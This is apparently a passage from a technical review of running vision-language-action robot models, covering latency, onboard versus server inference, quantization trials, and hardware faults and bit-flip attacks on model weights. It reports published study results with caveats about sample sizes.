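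With blocking execution, this measure fell steadily as the delay grew. With real-time chunking, it stayed the same even when the total delay exceeded 300 ms. Even after the researchers subtracted the pauses from the blocking times, the robot progressed faster with real-time chunking, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. Averaging successive chunks worked only without added delay. With 100 or 200 ms added, the arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

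The robot could retry every task except lighting the candle until time ran out, so some errors caused by delay would only have slowed it down. But on the candle task, real-time chunking also had a large advantage in the final score. Truongcao, Nhu and colleagues (2026), in *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation*, found a similar gain in speed on a cheaper arm. Putting a garlic bulb in a bowl took 36.8 seconds with blocking execution, 29.2 seconds with real-time chunking and 27.4 seconds after they improved the software. They report one time for each method and don't give the number of trials.

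Even with smooth transitions, the robot still acts on old images. Yang and colleagues point out that an asynchronous robot takes between Δ and Δ + *L* to react, where Δ is the inference time and *L* here is the time between the starts of two consecutive inferences. In the example above, where a new inference starts every 25 actions, the robot takes 0.12 to 0.62 seconds to react. They measured an inference time of 1.4 seconds for π0.5 on a Jetson Orin, so a robot that starts each inference as soon as the last one ends would take 1.4 to 2.8 seconds.

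Black and colleagues saw no loss on real robots, but in their simulations, success with real-time chunking fell as the delay grew. The simulated chunks had only 20 actions, so a delay of a few actions used up a larger part of each chunk.

Yang and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network to predict what the model would see when an inference ends, given the actions the robot is about to take. The prediction can account for the robot's own movements, but presumably not for a person who walks in unexpectedly. Chef Robotics used a related remedy in *Latency-Aware Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), measuring three sources of delay in its robots and shifting the actions in the training data to compensate.

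### Onboard computers and servers in *Offload or Overload*

The VLA-Perf calculations favoured servers over onboard computers on any good network. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on real robots. Six of the seven researchers work for Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, and the other is at UC Berkeley.

The robots were a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot that costs about $2,000; a Stretch 3, a $25,000 wheeled robot with an arm; and a pair of fixed SO-101 arms that cost about $300 each. The onboard computers were three Jetsons: an 8 GB Orin Nano, a 32 GB AGX Orin and a 128 GB Thor. The models could also run on a nearby machine with an NVIDIA L4 graphics card, a nearby DGX Spark workstation or an A100 in Microsoft's cloud. The robots connected over Wi-Fi 6 or a private 5G network.

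The researchers repeated each robot task 20 times. In one task, the TurtleBot mapped a laboratory. In another, it drove around a corner and met an obstacle that was not on its map. The Stretch had to check whether a door was open. The two arms, controlled by π0.5 with real-time chunking, had 70 seconds to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box.

Memory was the first obstacle. The operating system and the software for mapping, planning, driving and handling objects need about 50 GB together. The 32 GB Orin could run the programs one at a time but could not hold them all at once, and loading each one when needed would take many seconds. DreamZero, a model that predicts future video along with the robot's actions, needs more than 120 GB. The researchers tested it only on recorded video. One inference took 6.2 seconds on the A100 and 19.3 seconds on the Thor, far more than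 the one second allowed.

The tape task shows when a faster computer helps:

| Computer | Time to produce a chunk | Successful attempts | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 in the cloud | 60 ms | 80% | 34 s |
| Jetson Thor | 144 ms | 80% | 34 s |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 440 ms | 30% | 42 s |

The server was more than twice as fast as the Thor, which matches the direction of the calculations, but the robot performed no better with it. On the Orin, the arms ran out of actions before the next chunk was ready, so they moved in jerks and mostly failed to pick up the tape or hand it over. With 20 attempts each, the fall from 16 successes to 6 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Pohland and colleagues call it a 50% drop, meaning 50 percentage points; the relative drop is more than 60%.

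A delay of this size does less harm in some tasks than in others. Nguyen and colleagues ran a different model, GR00T N1.6, on an AGX Orin at about 470 ms per chunk, and their ALOHA robot succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts at putting blocks in a box and 17 of 20 at a sorting task. Those objects lay still on a table, whereas in the tape task an error of a few centimetres was enough to make the robot drop or miss the tape.

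Slower computers also affected the other tasks. Building the map took 59% longer on the Thor than on the A100, and 383% longer on the Orin. Checking the door took 312 seconds on the A100, 360 on the Thor and 511 on the Orin. In the obstacle test, which was the most relevant to safety, the TurtleBot avoided the obstacle in 70% of attempts with the Orin Nano and in every attempt with the other computers. The Nano updated the map about as quickly as the others on average, but some updates took up to half a second, and these caused the failures.

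### Battery life with and without an onboard computer

Pohland and colleagues measured the power that the computers drew during each task and used it to calculate a Stretch robot's battery life, rather than draining a battery. The robot stores 216 watt-hours, and its sensors and motors draw about 30 watts. With a 6-watt Raspberry Pi that only forwards data to a server, it would run for 216/36, or six hours. The researchers report that offloading lengthens battery life by up to 160%, which implies that the robot would run for about 2.3 hours with the onboard computer, and that this computer draws roughly 64 watts.

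The gain would be far smaller for a heavy robot, whose motors use most of the energy. Replacing the Thor with the Orin would save little, because the Orin drew only slightly less power and ran the models much more slowly.

### Network delay and video compression

The A100 success rates were measured over a nearly ideal connection, with a round trip below 15 ms. The researchers then ran π0.5 on the DGX Spark and added a delay averaging 10 ms in each direction, with a standard deviation of 15 ms. Success on the tape task fell from 80% to 70%. With the same delay on the faster A100, it returned to 80%. Success on the obstacle test fell from 100% to 80%.

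Pohland and colleagues conclude that a few tens of milliseconds of delay can cut accuracy by more than 10%. The evidence from the tape task is weak. The paper does not state the number of attempts in this test, and if it was 20 again, the fall from 80% to 70% is a difference of two attempts. Replacing the A100 with the Thor had added 84 ms without any loss, so it would be surprising if an average of 20 ms did much harm. The fall may be due to chance or to jitter, since some messages took much longer than the average. The loss in the obstacle test makes a real effect more likely.

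Images need much more bandwidth than actions. Three cameras sending 640-by-480-pixel images 30 times a second used about 100 megabits per second with lossless compression. Ordinary lossy video compression reduced this to 12 or 6.5 megabits per second but also reduced success. For the TurtleBot's map, the researchers lowered the resolution and the frame rate instead. With the full stream of 20.3 megabits per second, the system found 59 kinds of object. It found 71% of them with one full-resolution image a second, and 81% with 160-by-120-pixel images at the full 15 a second.

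Some of this loss looks avoidable. A set of three images in the tape task is about 3.3 megabits, and π0.5 uses only the latest set for each chunk. A robot could send three sets a second without reducing image quality using about 10 megabits per second, though each set would still take 33 ms to send over a 100-megabit-per-second link. Training the model on compressed images might also help, but Pohland and colleagues tested neither option.

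### Sharing servers among robots

Several robots can share one server, which spreads its cost. On the A100, Pohland and colleagues processed one request for π0.5 in 63 ms and four together in 158 ms, only slightly longer than the Thor needs for a single robot. The four requests needed 8.7 GB of memory, while four separate copies of the model would take about 32 GB. Processing requests together let the server handle 1.6 times as many in a given time for π0.5 and 3.6 times as many for a language model, but it brought no gain for SAM, a model that outlines objects in images.

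Sharing a server or its radio link can also add the delay that the server is supposed to remove. When the A100 ran π0.5 and the mapping software together, π0.5 took 75% longer with the default scheduler and 230% longer when both programs could use the whole GPU. Reserving 90% of the arithmetic units for π0.5 reduced its slowdown to 3%, but each map update then took 261% longer. On the shared Wi-Fi link, the round trip for an idle device rose to an average of nearly 25 ms, with a standard deviation of up to 50 ms, as the researchers added simulated robots that each sent 50 megabits per second. That is at least as much delay as they had added in the tape and obstacle tests.

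In *Where Does a Robot Think*, Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026) make a commercial case for having robots share a server. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, and they measured a server's capacity but not how well robots performed. They ran DreamZero on a B300, a recent NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and assumed a network round trip of 10 ms. Each inference yields 1.6 seconds of movement, so a robot stalls if the next result takes longer than that. With seven robots, 99% of results arrived within 1.16 seconds and none came too late. At that rate, a server with eight such GPUs could replace 56 onboard Thors.

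To reach this speed, the analysts cut the model's refinement to a single step without the retraining that normally accompanies this change, and they acknowledge that they did not check the quality of the actions. Even without stalls, the last action in each chunk relies on images that are at least 1.6 seconds old. The analysts expect GPU sharing to work far better for models such as π0, with capacity growing almost in proportion to the number of requests processed together. The measured gain for four π0.5 requests was much smaller, at 1.6 times, at least on an A100.

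### Slow planners and fast controllers

A two-speed design, with a large model for planning and a small one for control, can also divide the work between a server and the robot. The planner updates its plan a few times a second, while the controller often runs hundreds of times a second. Chiam and colleagues argue that the planner can move to a data centre because the controller keeps working while it waits for the next plan. The controller has to stay on the robot, since it can't tolerate the jitter of a wireless link.

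Black and colleagues note that the division limits the size of the fast part and requires its own training method. The fast controller can keep a robot balanced, but it will smoothly carry out the wrong movement if the plan is out of date. Yang and colleagues use a flexible version of the division on a single onboard computer. Their software skips the large vision-language part as long as the small prediction network predicts the scene with high confidence, and runs the large part again when confidence drops. None of these trials compared a planner on a server with the same planner on the robot.

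### What the companies chose

Figure, which builds humanoid robots, says on its website that perception, movement and reasoning all run on board. Its *Helix* describes the VLA model of that name as the first to run entirely on low-power GPUs inside a robot. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a new learned controller for the whole body, System 0, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

Physical Intelligence leans towards running models off the robot. It expects onboard chips to improve but the best models to grow as well, and does not want to be "forever limited" to what fits on a mobile robot. In its example of a mobile robot with a wired connection to a server, the model takes 97 ms of the 139 ms total and the network takes 21 ms. Chiam and colleagues report that the company's newer π0.7 model runs away from the robot on a single H100, a data-centre GPU.

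The company's standard arrangement is a GPU attached to each robot, with remote inference for robots that lack one, according to a case study by its cloud supplier, Modal (2026). The cloud connection adds 10 to 15 ms of delay. The two companies built it on a protocol that doesn't hold up new data while waiting for a lost packet, because such stalls would disturb the control loop.

Physical Intelligence (2026) wants developers to use its models over the internet, much as they use language models. Sacra, an investor-research site, reports in its profile *Physical Intelligence* that the company opened a test version of such a service in October 2026.

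Google offers a Gemini Robotics model that runs on the robot and an earlier one that runs partly in the cloud. Maginative's *Google Announces On-Device Gemini Robotics Model* reports the company's claim that the onboard version is almost as capable as the earlier one. In Google's internal tests, robots folded shirts and closed zips without a network. Chiam and colleagues nevertheless expect Google and NVIDIA to run most of the heavy computation in data centres and keep a small model on the robot for control and safety. They expect smaller companies with narrow tasks to start by running their models on the robot. These choices fit the companies' products, but company announcements are weak evidence that one arrangement works better than another.

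### Outages and rare harm

None of these trials tested how a robot that depends on a server behaves when the connection is cut. Pohland and colleagues added delay and, in their compression tests, made sure no data was lost. Chiam and colleagues assumed a steady 10 ms delay. If the link fails after a robot receives a one-second chunk 120 ms after the exposure, the robot has at most 0.88 seconds of movement left. An arm can usually stop and hold its position, but that may be a poor choice if it is holding a lit match.

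According to Chiam and colleagues, a remotely controlled robot needs a timer that detects late answers, a regular signal that confirms the connection, an age limit beyond which it discards remote actions, and a simple onboard controller that can take over. The walking robot of Minelli and colleagues already has something similar. Its software sets the walking speed to zero between inferences, and a separate controller handles the legs, so the robot would probably stand still if the model stopped answering, though the researchers did not test this. An outage can also affect a whole fleet at once, as happened to driverless cars during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

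Some robots also use the network to get help from people. Physical Intelligence describes robots that fold laundry and pack orders for customers, with remote staff helping when the model gets stuck. Such a robot would lose that help without a connection, even if its model runs on board.

The trials are also far too short to measure rare harm. If twenty attempts pass without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 15% per attempt, at 95% confidence. Black and colleagues ran the longest of these tests, recording 28 hours. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one injury every nine hours.

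## Robot trials of compressed models

A compressed model's outputs differ slightly from the original's, so on a robot it soon receives inputs that the original would never have received. Researchers have run most closed-loop tests of compressed models in simulation.

### How a small error grows

The same offline error can be harmless in one compressed model and ruinous in another, because each movement of a robot affects the camera view that the model uses to choose the next one. Suppose, as an invented example, that compression adds an error of 0.1 mm to every movement of an arm. If the errors only add up, the arm is 1 cm off course after 100 movements. However, being off course also makes the camera view less like the training data, which makes the model's next movement a little worse. If each movement enlarges the existing deviation by 5% and adds another 0.1 mm, the arm is 26 cm off after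 100 movements. If the model instead corrects 5% of the deviation with each movement, the deviation never exceeds 2 mm.

In *Quantizing in the Loop*, Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026) call the growing kind of error quantization drift and trace it partly to the calibration data. Quantization software rounds most coarsely where precision appears not to matter in those data. For example, a layer might compute *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. If *x*₂ is almost zero in every human demonstration, an error of 0.3 in *w*₂ has almost no effect, so the software accepts it. If the robot then strays into a situation where *x*₂ is 1, the output is wrong by 0.3, and the robot moves even further from the demonstrations.

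The researchers measured how the inputs to each layer of a 2-bit model differed from the calibration data. Situations the model itself had caused accounted for 45% of the difference in the language model and up to 83% in the part that generates actions. Changes in lighting and camera view accounted for the rest.

### A distilled model that never finished its task

Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, examined one failure in detail. Jia cut Octo, an open robot model, from 12 layers to eight and trained the smaller model to reproduce both the original's internal states and the recorded actions. The smaller model had 86% of the original's parameters and ran only 8% faster.

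On 600 recorded trajectories, the student predicted the gripper's movements 99.6% as accurately as the teacher did, and its error in the direction of movement was the same. Jia then had both models put an eggplant into a basket with a simulated arm. The teacher succeeded in 40 of 72 attempts and the student in none. A closer look at 24 of the attempts located the failure:

| Stage reached | Teacher | Student |
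|---|---|---|
| Moved the eggplant | 20 | 18 |
| Grasped it | 20 | 11 |
| Held it for at least five steps | 19 | 11 |
| Brought it to the basket | 15 | 0 |

In four difficult starting positions, the student's commands were on average about 7 mm lower per step than the teacher's, and 10 mm lower in the last third of the attempt. The student seemed not to lift the eggplant enough, which should be easy to fix.

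More training on the same data did not help. The student failed all 24 attempts after 5,000 further steps and all 36 after 10,000. When Jia added recordings of similar tasks from another dataset, the student's gripper and wrist movements became statistically closer to the teacher's, but it still failed all 24 attempts. Adding a constant upward correction of 2 to 20 mm to every command produced at most one success in 36 attempts. The same corrections made the teacher worse, so they did affect the arm. Jia also set a lower limit on the vertical command once the gripper began to close. The student grasped the eggplant as often as before but succeeded in at most two of 36 attempts, no more than without the limit.

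The repair that worked was adding recordings of the teacher to the training data. Jia recorded 324 of the teacher's successful attempts in the simulator and used them for half of each training batch, keeping the total amount of training the same. In an otherwise identical training run without the recordings, the student's success rate stayed at or near zero. From starting positions that the recordings did not include, the repaired student succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts and the teacher in 17, so eight layers were enough for this task.

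Jia thinks the student had lacked training in the situations its own actions lead to. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the recordings also supplied the simulator's images and the teacher's own choices of action, and they included only successful attempts. Any of these could have made the difference. The study covers one model and one task in one simulator, and Jia could not extend it to three similar tasks because the teacher almost never succeeded at them. It still shows that a compressed model can pass a fairly large offline test and be useless. Twenty-four simulated attempts were enough to discover this, but they would be too few to detect a loss of a few percentage points.

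### Smaller losses under disturbed conditions

In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) looked for losses of that size in more than 180,000 simulated attempts by four VLA models: π0.5, GR00T N1.5, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, a faster relative of OpenVLA. In each comparison they changed only the quantization method and kept the trained model, the choice of layers and the software the same. Some attempts used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects at which these models succeed more than 90% of the time. Others used LIBERO-plus, which alters the camera position, lighting, wording of the instruction or layout of the objects.

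Quantizing most of the weights to 4 bits reliably reduced peak memory, from 7.0 GiB to 3.0–3.5 GiB for π0.5 and from 15.6 GiB to 5.4–6.5 GiB for OpenVLA-OFT. The reduction is less than fourfold because some layers and the intermediate results stay in 16 bits.

The researchers compared plain rounding with general methods that use calibration data, such as AWQ, and with methods designed for VLA models. One of the latter, *ActQuant* (Akbari, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), gives more bits to the weights that matter most for the robot's actions. At 4 bits, plain rounding did as well as the more elaborate methods on LIBERO. Differences appeared on LIBERO-plus, here as changes from the 16-bit model in percentage points:

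| Model | 4-bit method | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Plain rounding | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | QuantVLA, designed for VLA models | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA | Plain rounding | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| UniVLA | AWQ | −0.7 | −4.3 |

Across all the models, compressed versions with no significant loss on LIBERO lost 1.5 to 4.3 points on LIBERO-plus. The disturbances themselves caused much larger losses, about 10 points for the 16-bit π0.5 and about 40 for the 16-bit UniVLA. The two effects also compounded. Under the strongest disturbances, GR00T succeeded in 56.2% of attempts at full precision and 43.8% with QuantVLA. Bukhari and colleagues suggest that a small error can change a decision in which the model already has low confidence, which fits Rane's finding that quantization often flips the decisions with the smallest margins.

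Offline error predicted these results poorly. For π0.5, the error in predicted movements ranged from 0.2% to 3.6% across plain rounding and the general methods, but success did not differ. ActQuant's error was about the same as AWQ's, but only ActQuant reduced success on LIBERO-plus. QuantVLA produced a 15% error in GR00T without measurably reducing its success on LIBERO.

The software that runs a model can affect its score as much as quantization does. The same 16-bit π0.5 scored 3.7 points lower on LIBERO-plus with ActQuant's software than with Bukhari and colleagues' software. ActQuant's software starts every action chunk from the same random numbers, so the robot may repeat an unsuccessful movement instead of varying it. Reusing the same numbers could explain about half of the gap. Researchers who ran the original and quantized models on different software would wrongly attribute the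 whole gap to quantization.

### A crash caused by one camera frame

One of the quantized models stopped working because a single value exceeded 65,504, the largest that a 16-bit floating-point number can hold. AWQ multiplies groups of weights by a factor before rounding them and divides the matching activations by the same factor to compensate. A factor below one therefore makes the activations larger. For example, an activation of 20,000 divided by 0.25 becomes 80,000, which is over the limit.

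Bukhari and colleagues believe that this is how one camera frame crashed the server running π0.5. The remaining 68 of 500 attempts counted as failures, which lowered the success rate for that group of tasks to 84.4%. In the 432 attempts that ran, it was 97.7%. AWQ's small offline error had not indicated this risk. For a physical robot, such a crash would be like losing the connection to its server.

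### Why fewer bits rarely meant faster inference

On an H100, all 14 quantized versions of π0.5 were slower than the 16-bit model on the same software. They were 6% to 37% slower with standard software, and with one specialised routine inference took almost seven times as long. The quantized layers process the images and the instruction in a single pass, so most of their work is compute-bound and gains little from smaller weights. The chip also has to convert the 4-bit weights to another format before it can multiply them. The memory-bound action expert could gain more, but every method tested on π0.5 left it in 16 bits.

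With the model's official software, one inference took 130.5 ms, including 11 ms for the layers that these methods quantize. Even if those layers had taken no time, inference would have been only 9% faster.

On a Jetson Thor, the 4-bit versions of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT were 13% to 93% slower than the 16-bit models. Some 4-bit versions were 4% to 14% faster on an L4, a small data-centre card whose memory is slow relative to its arithmetic. Compiling π0.5 on the Thor without quantizing it reduced its latency from 241 to 126 ms.

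However, 4-bit models can run faster than 16-bit ones. In *FoldQuantVLA*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used 4 bits for both weights and activations, in the language model as well as the action expert, and wrote GPU routines that multiply 4-bit integers directly. On a Jetson AGX Orin, their models ran 1.20 to 1.33 times as fast as compiled 16-bit versions. The latency of GR00T N1.7 fell from 146 to 119 ms. The slowdowns in LoopQ therefore came more from the choice of layers and the available software than from any limit of 4-bit arithmetic.

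### Sensitive layers

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VLAQuantBench*, found larger losses at 4 bits across 94,574 simulated attempts. Plain rounding reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of LIBERO tasks from 96% to 82%, probably because they also quantized the layers that produce the actions, which Bukhari and colleagues had not quantized in this model.

The last of these layers has only 28,672 of the 7.44 billion quantized weights. In a test with 3-bit weights, quantizing this layer alone reduced success from 92.5% to 12.5%, while quantizing every other layer instead gave 93.5%. The layer outputs the movements directly, so no later layer can dampen its errors. But the output layer of π0.5 tolerated 4 bits well, so developers cannot assume that the last layer is always the sensitive one.

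Testing a model's parts one at a time can also mislead. Xu, Jin and colleagues rounded the weights and activations in π0.5's action expert to 4 bits without calibration data. Quantizing one group of layers lowered the success rate by 1 percentage point and quantizing another lowered it by 5.5, but quantizing both lowered it by 97.5. The success rate was 7% when they added a third group and 70.5% when they quantized the whole action expert. Calibration on two simulated episodes removed these severe failures, so they are not inherent to 4-bit numbers.

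### Models at 2 bits and below

The choice of method matters much more below 4 bits. Akbari and colleagues report that π0.5 compressed with ActQuant had a 94.8% success rate on LIBERO at 3 bits per weight and 48% at 2 bits. The rival methods they tested scored zero at 2 bits. They also report that a compressed π0.5 matched the success rate of the 16-bit version on a physical UR3 arm. These bit counts exclude the action expert, which stays at higher precision. Bukhari and colleagues found that 3-bit ActQuant lowered π0.5's score on LIBERO-plus by 5.3 points, about as much as plain rounding to 3 bits did.

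Chen and colleagues quantized the action expert to 2 bits as well. Their method, also called LoopQ, is unrelated to the benchmark. They first quantize the model in the usual way and let it control the robot for 256 episodes. They then quantize the original model again, with one situation from each episode added to the calibration data. This makes the quantized model more precise on inputs the robot actually meets. Finally, they adjust a small table of values in each layer so that the action expert receives nearly the same information as in the original.

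The researchers compared the result with QTIP and QuIP#, two methods developed for language models:

| Version of π0.5 | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 96.4% | 76.5% | 59 of 75 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2 bits | 97.6% | 74.9% | 58 of 75 |
| QTIP, 2 bits | 97.6% | 72.6% | 49 of 75 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 96.3% | 66.2% | 31 of 75 |

All four versions look equally good on LIBERO. In the physical trials, a robot arm had to stack a cup, put a lemon in a lidded bin and move two objects into a box. The QuIP# version succeeded about half as often as the original. LIBERO-plus ranked the four versions correctly but understated the largest gap.

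The physical comparison favours the researchers' own method, because its additional calibration data came from the arm used in the trials. Collecting those data also meant letting a less accurate 2-bit model move a real arm, which may be acceptable when the arm is handling a lemon but not a heavy tool. The 75 attempts per version are too few to establish that the 2-bit model is as good as the original, since its true success rate could be around 14 percentage points lower.

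The model file shrank from 6.47 to 1.58 GB. At 1 bit per weight, π0.5 still succeeded in 80% of attempts on LIBERO and 50% on LIBERO-plus. How far a layer can be compressed depends on the method. *SACQ* (2026) keeps the image-processing part of GR00T N1.7 at 4 bits because it was sensitive to lower precision, while Chen and colleagues quantized this part to 2 bits and lost only 1.4 points on LIBERO-plus.

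### Four-bit models on physical arms

Physical trials are less reassuring about 4-bit weights than LoopQ's results. In LoopQ, none of the four models lost more than about 2 points with plain rounding, even under disturbed conditions. Xu, Jin and colleagues had a Franka arm attempt two tasks 50 times in each condition. With 8 bits for weights and activations, success stayed within 6 points of the original model's. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, π0.5 picked up the object in 22% of attempts, compared with 80% at 8 bits for both. The same 4-bit format had not lowered π0.5's success in simulation.

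Quantizing the activations caused at most 40 points of this loss, so the 4-bit weights alone must have caused at least 12. The researchers trained separate versions of the model for the physical arm, so the simulated and physical results are not strictly comparable. Still, a model's score in simulation did not guarantee similar performance on hardware.

Ho and colleagues got better results with their more careful method. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 87.5% of 80 physical attempts at full precision, 80% with 4-bit weights and activations, and 92.5% when two sensitive types of layer used 8 bits. The drop from 87.5% to 80% could easily be due to chance.

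As in the offline tests, averages hid some losses. In one of the simulated benchmarks, the average success rate over seven tasks fell only from 62.2% to 61.2% at 4 bits, but success at putting an eggplant in a basket fell from 92.5% to 58%, while several other tasks improved. A particular model can run at 4 bits with almost no loss in performance on a particular task if its sensitive layers keep more precision, but a high average on a benchmark where scores are already near the maximum is weak evidence of that.

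Evidence from hardware remains scarce. The physical trials by Chen, Ho, Xu and their colleagues total roughly 2,000 attempts, while LoopQ and VLAQuantBench together contain more than 275,000 simulated ones. Nearly all of these tests score only whether the robot completed the task, or how much of it. As Ho and colleagues point out, a yes-or-no score leaves out smoothness and contact forces. An arm that gently misses a cup and one that slams into the table both count as failures, and an arm that hits something on the way to the basket can still count as a success.

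The closest thing to a safety finding comes from Ho and colleagues, who stopped trials of an 8-bit version of GR00T N1.7 to protect the robot because its movements were so jerky. They had made this version with a standard NVIDIA tool. It stacked one block on another in 30% of attempts, compared with 70% for the original. On recorded observations, however, its actions had been almost identical to the original's, with a median similarity of 0.999 out of 1.

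## Experiments with injected faults and attacks

The trials described so far used working hardware and untampered sensor data. In a fault-injection experiment, researchers deliberately disturb the computer or its input and observe what goes wrong. The share of faults that cause harm depends heavily on which faults the researchers inject.

### How hardware faults arise

Cosmic rays constantly produce neutrons in the atmosphere. A neutron that hits an atom in a chip can release enough charge to flip a stored bit. Engineers call this a soft error because the circuit remains intact and works again once software rewrites the bit. Ageing does lasting damage that slows transistors over the years, until some signals arrive too late. Heat also slows many circuits and makes memory cells lose their charge faster.

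A robot's own motors can also cause faults by pulling down the supply voltage. In *Cutting the Cord*, Shaw, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a two-armed mobile robot for about $1,200, with 17 motors and a Jetson Orin Nano. Each motor can draw 2.7 A when it stalls, so all 17 could draw 46 A, or about 550 watts at 12 V, from a power station rated at 300 watts. When the computer and motors shared a supply, moving several joints at once made the voltage collapse from 12.2 V to 0.3 V in all five trials, and the robot needed a full restart. The researchers then gave the computer its own supply line and limited the motors' torque and acceleration. The voltage stayed at about 12 V in five one-minute trials, but the two changes were tested together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

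Such a collapse is at least obvious. A smaller dip may corrupt a single calculation without any error message.

### Bit flips in floating-point and integer weights

The harm from a flipped bit depends on the number format. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01111110, or 126, and the format subtracts 127 to get 2⁻¹. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11111110, or 254, which makes the number 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit changes 0.5 by only 0.00000006. In the common 16-bit format with five exponent bits, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 2¹²⁷, as in the 32-bit format.

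An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so flipping one bit can shift a weight by at most 128 steps, or 1.28 with the step of 0.01 from the earlier quantization example. At that step, the integer 35 stands for a weight of 0.35. The worst flip, in the sign bit, subtracts 128 and gives −93, or a weight of −0.93.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in OpenVLA-OFT. In bfloat16, one flip in a top exponent bit moved the model's output by 38% of its normal scale, and ten or more random flips produced invalid numbers. In 8-bit form, 300 random flips moved the output by about 0.5%.

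Integer weights therefore limit the damage from a random fault, but they also make it harder to notice. A program can easily reject 10³⁸, whereas −0.93 looks like any other weight. The scale that converts the integers back to real values is usually a floating-point number, and many weights share it. Gao and colleagues left the scales intact, so their results exclude bit flips in the scales, which may be the most damaging.

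### Neutron-beam tests

To measure how often particles cause errors, researchers put a running chip in a neutron beam. *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of a Google accelerator that draws at most 2 watts and computes with 8-bit numbers. One minute in the beam delivered as many neutrons as 1,844 years of natural exposure. A Raspberry Pi outside the beam sent images to the accelerator and compared each output with a correct one from an earlier run. A fault can have no effect, stop the program, or change the output without warning (silent data corruption).

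Few of the silent errors changed the class that the six image classifiers chose. The main exception was the first step, which cuts the picture into patches and converts them into numbers. About 15% of silent errors in that step changed the class in one standard model and 20% in a larger one. Later layers had more errors, but most of these did not change the class. Coelho and colleagues suggest duplicating only the first step, which needs little computation.

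Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Single Event Effect on RK3588 Neural Processing Unit*, exposed an embedded chip to a total of 8.25 billion neutrons per square centimetre and counted 14,018 soft errors in its neural accelerator. Nearly all of the errors changed the accelerator's recognition accuracy or inference time, sometimes for the better. The neutrons also made the accelerator hang and the system crash. At sea level, about 13 neutrons reach each square centimetre per hour, so a chip would take some 72,000 years to receive the same dose and would have roughly one error every five years. A fleet of 10,000 robots running day and night would have about five a day. The true rate may be higher, because the dose may include low-energy neutrons that the sea-level figure leaves out, in which case it corresponds to fewer than 72,000 years.

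*Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023) estimates that an image-classification accelerator on a reprogrammable chip would fail every four months on average at 40,000 feet above New York, while ordinary software on the same chip would run for more than 148 months between failures. The neutrons that cause these failures are several hundred times as frequent at that height as on the ground, so the result matters much more for high-flying aircraft than for warehouse robots.

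A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every inference until the program reloads the weights. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a small network that recognizes handwritten digits in a neutron beam. The network's accuracy stayed at about 82% in runs of roughly 20 minutes but fell sharply in two of six four-hour runs. If the beam was as strong as in Coelho and colleagues' experiment, four hours correspond to more than 400,000 years of natural exposure, so a machine that restarts every day would hardly ever accumulate that many faults.

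### Single-bit flips as a model of real faults

Flipping bits in software is cheaper than renting a neutron beam and shows where the fault started, but it can be unrealistic. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods on data-centre GPUs running the object detector YOLOv3. In the beam, 21% of silent errors changed the detections when the model used 16-bit numbers, and 27% did when it used 32-bit numbers. A realistic mixture of software faults came close to these shares. It produced 3.5 times as many changed detections as single-bit flips alone with 16-bit numbers, and 8.7 times as many with 32-bit numbers.

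This is probably because one particle can disrupt a circuit that controls 32 parallel calculations and corrupt a whole block of results. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) supports this explanation. It simulated a GPU's logic gates for more than three million hours, and single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Experiments that flip one bit at a time probably understate the danger on embedded GPUs too, though both of these studies used larger chips or models of them.

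### Faults that change a machine's movement

Beam tests usually check only the network's output. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on a Jetson Xavier or Orin to control a simulated car, and injected one, three or five bit flips into the software. Flips in perception did the least harm and flips in control the most, because control outputs go directly to the steering and pedals. A wrong detection may also disappear with the next camera image.

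In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a simulator. They flipped two bits in the network's stored weights and let the car drive on. Random flips caused no accidents. The researchers then searched for the flips that most distorted the planned path and applied them at dangerous moments. The car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 42% of runs and left its lane in 76%. It hit the vehicle ahead in 24.5% and had a side collision in 61%. Most of the harmful flips were in sign and exponent bits.

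Models that control robot arms also withstand random bit flips much better than chosen ones. Gao and colleagues found that three chosen flips in an 8-bit OpenVLA reduced its success on a set of simulated tasks from 88% to zero in 50 attempts, while 300 random flips left it at about the normal level. It took about 100 chosen flips to make π0 fail completely and about 300 for π0.5. On a physical arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 attempts with no flips, 16 of 20 with 100 random flips and none of 20 with 100 chosen flips.

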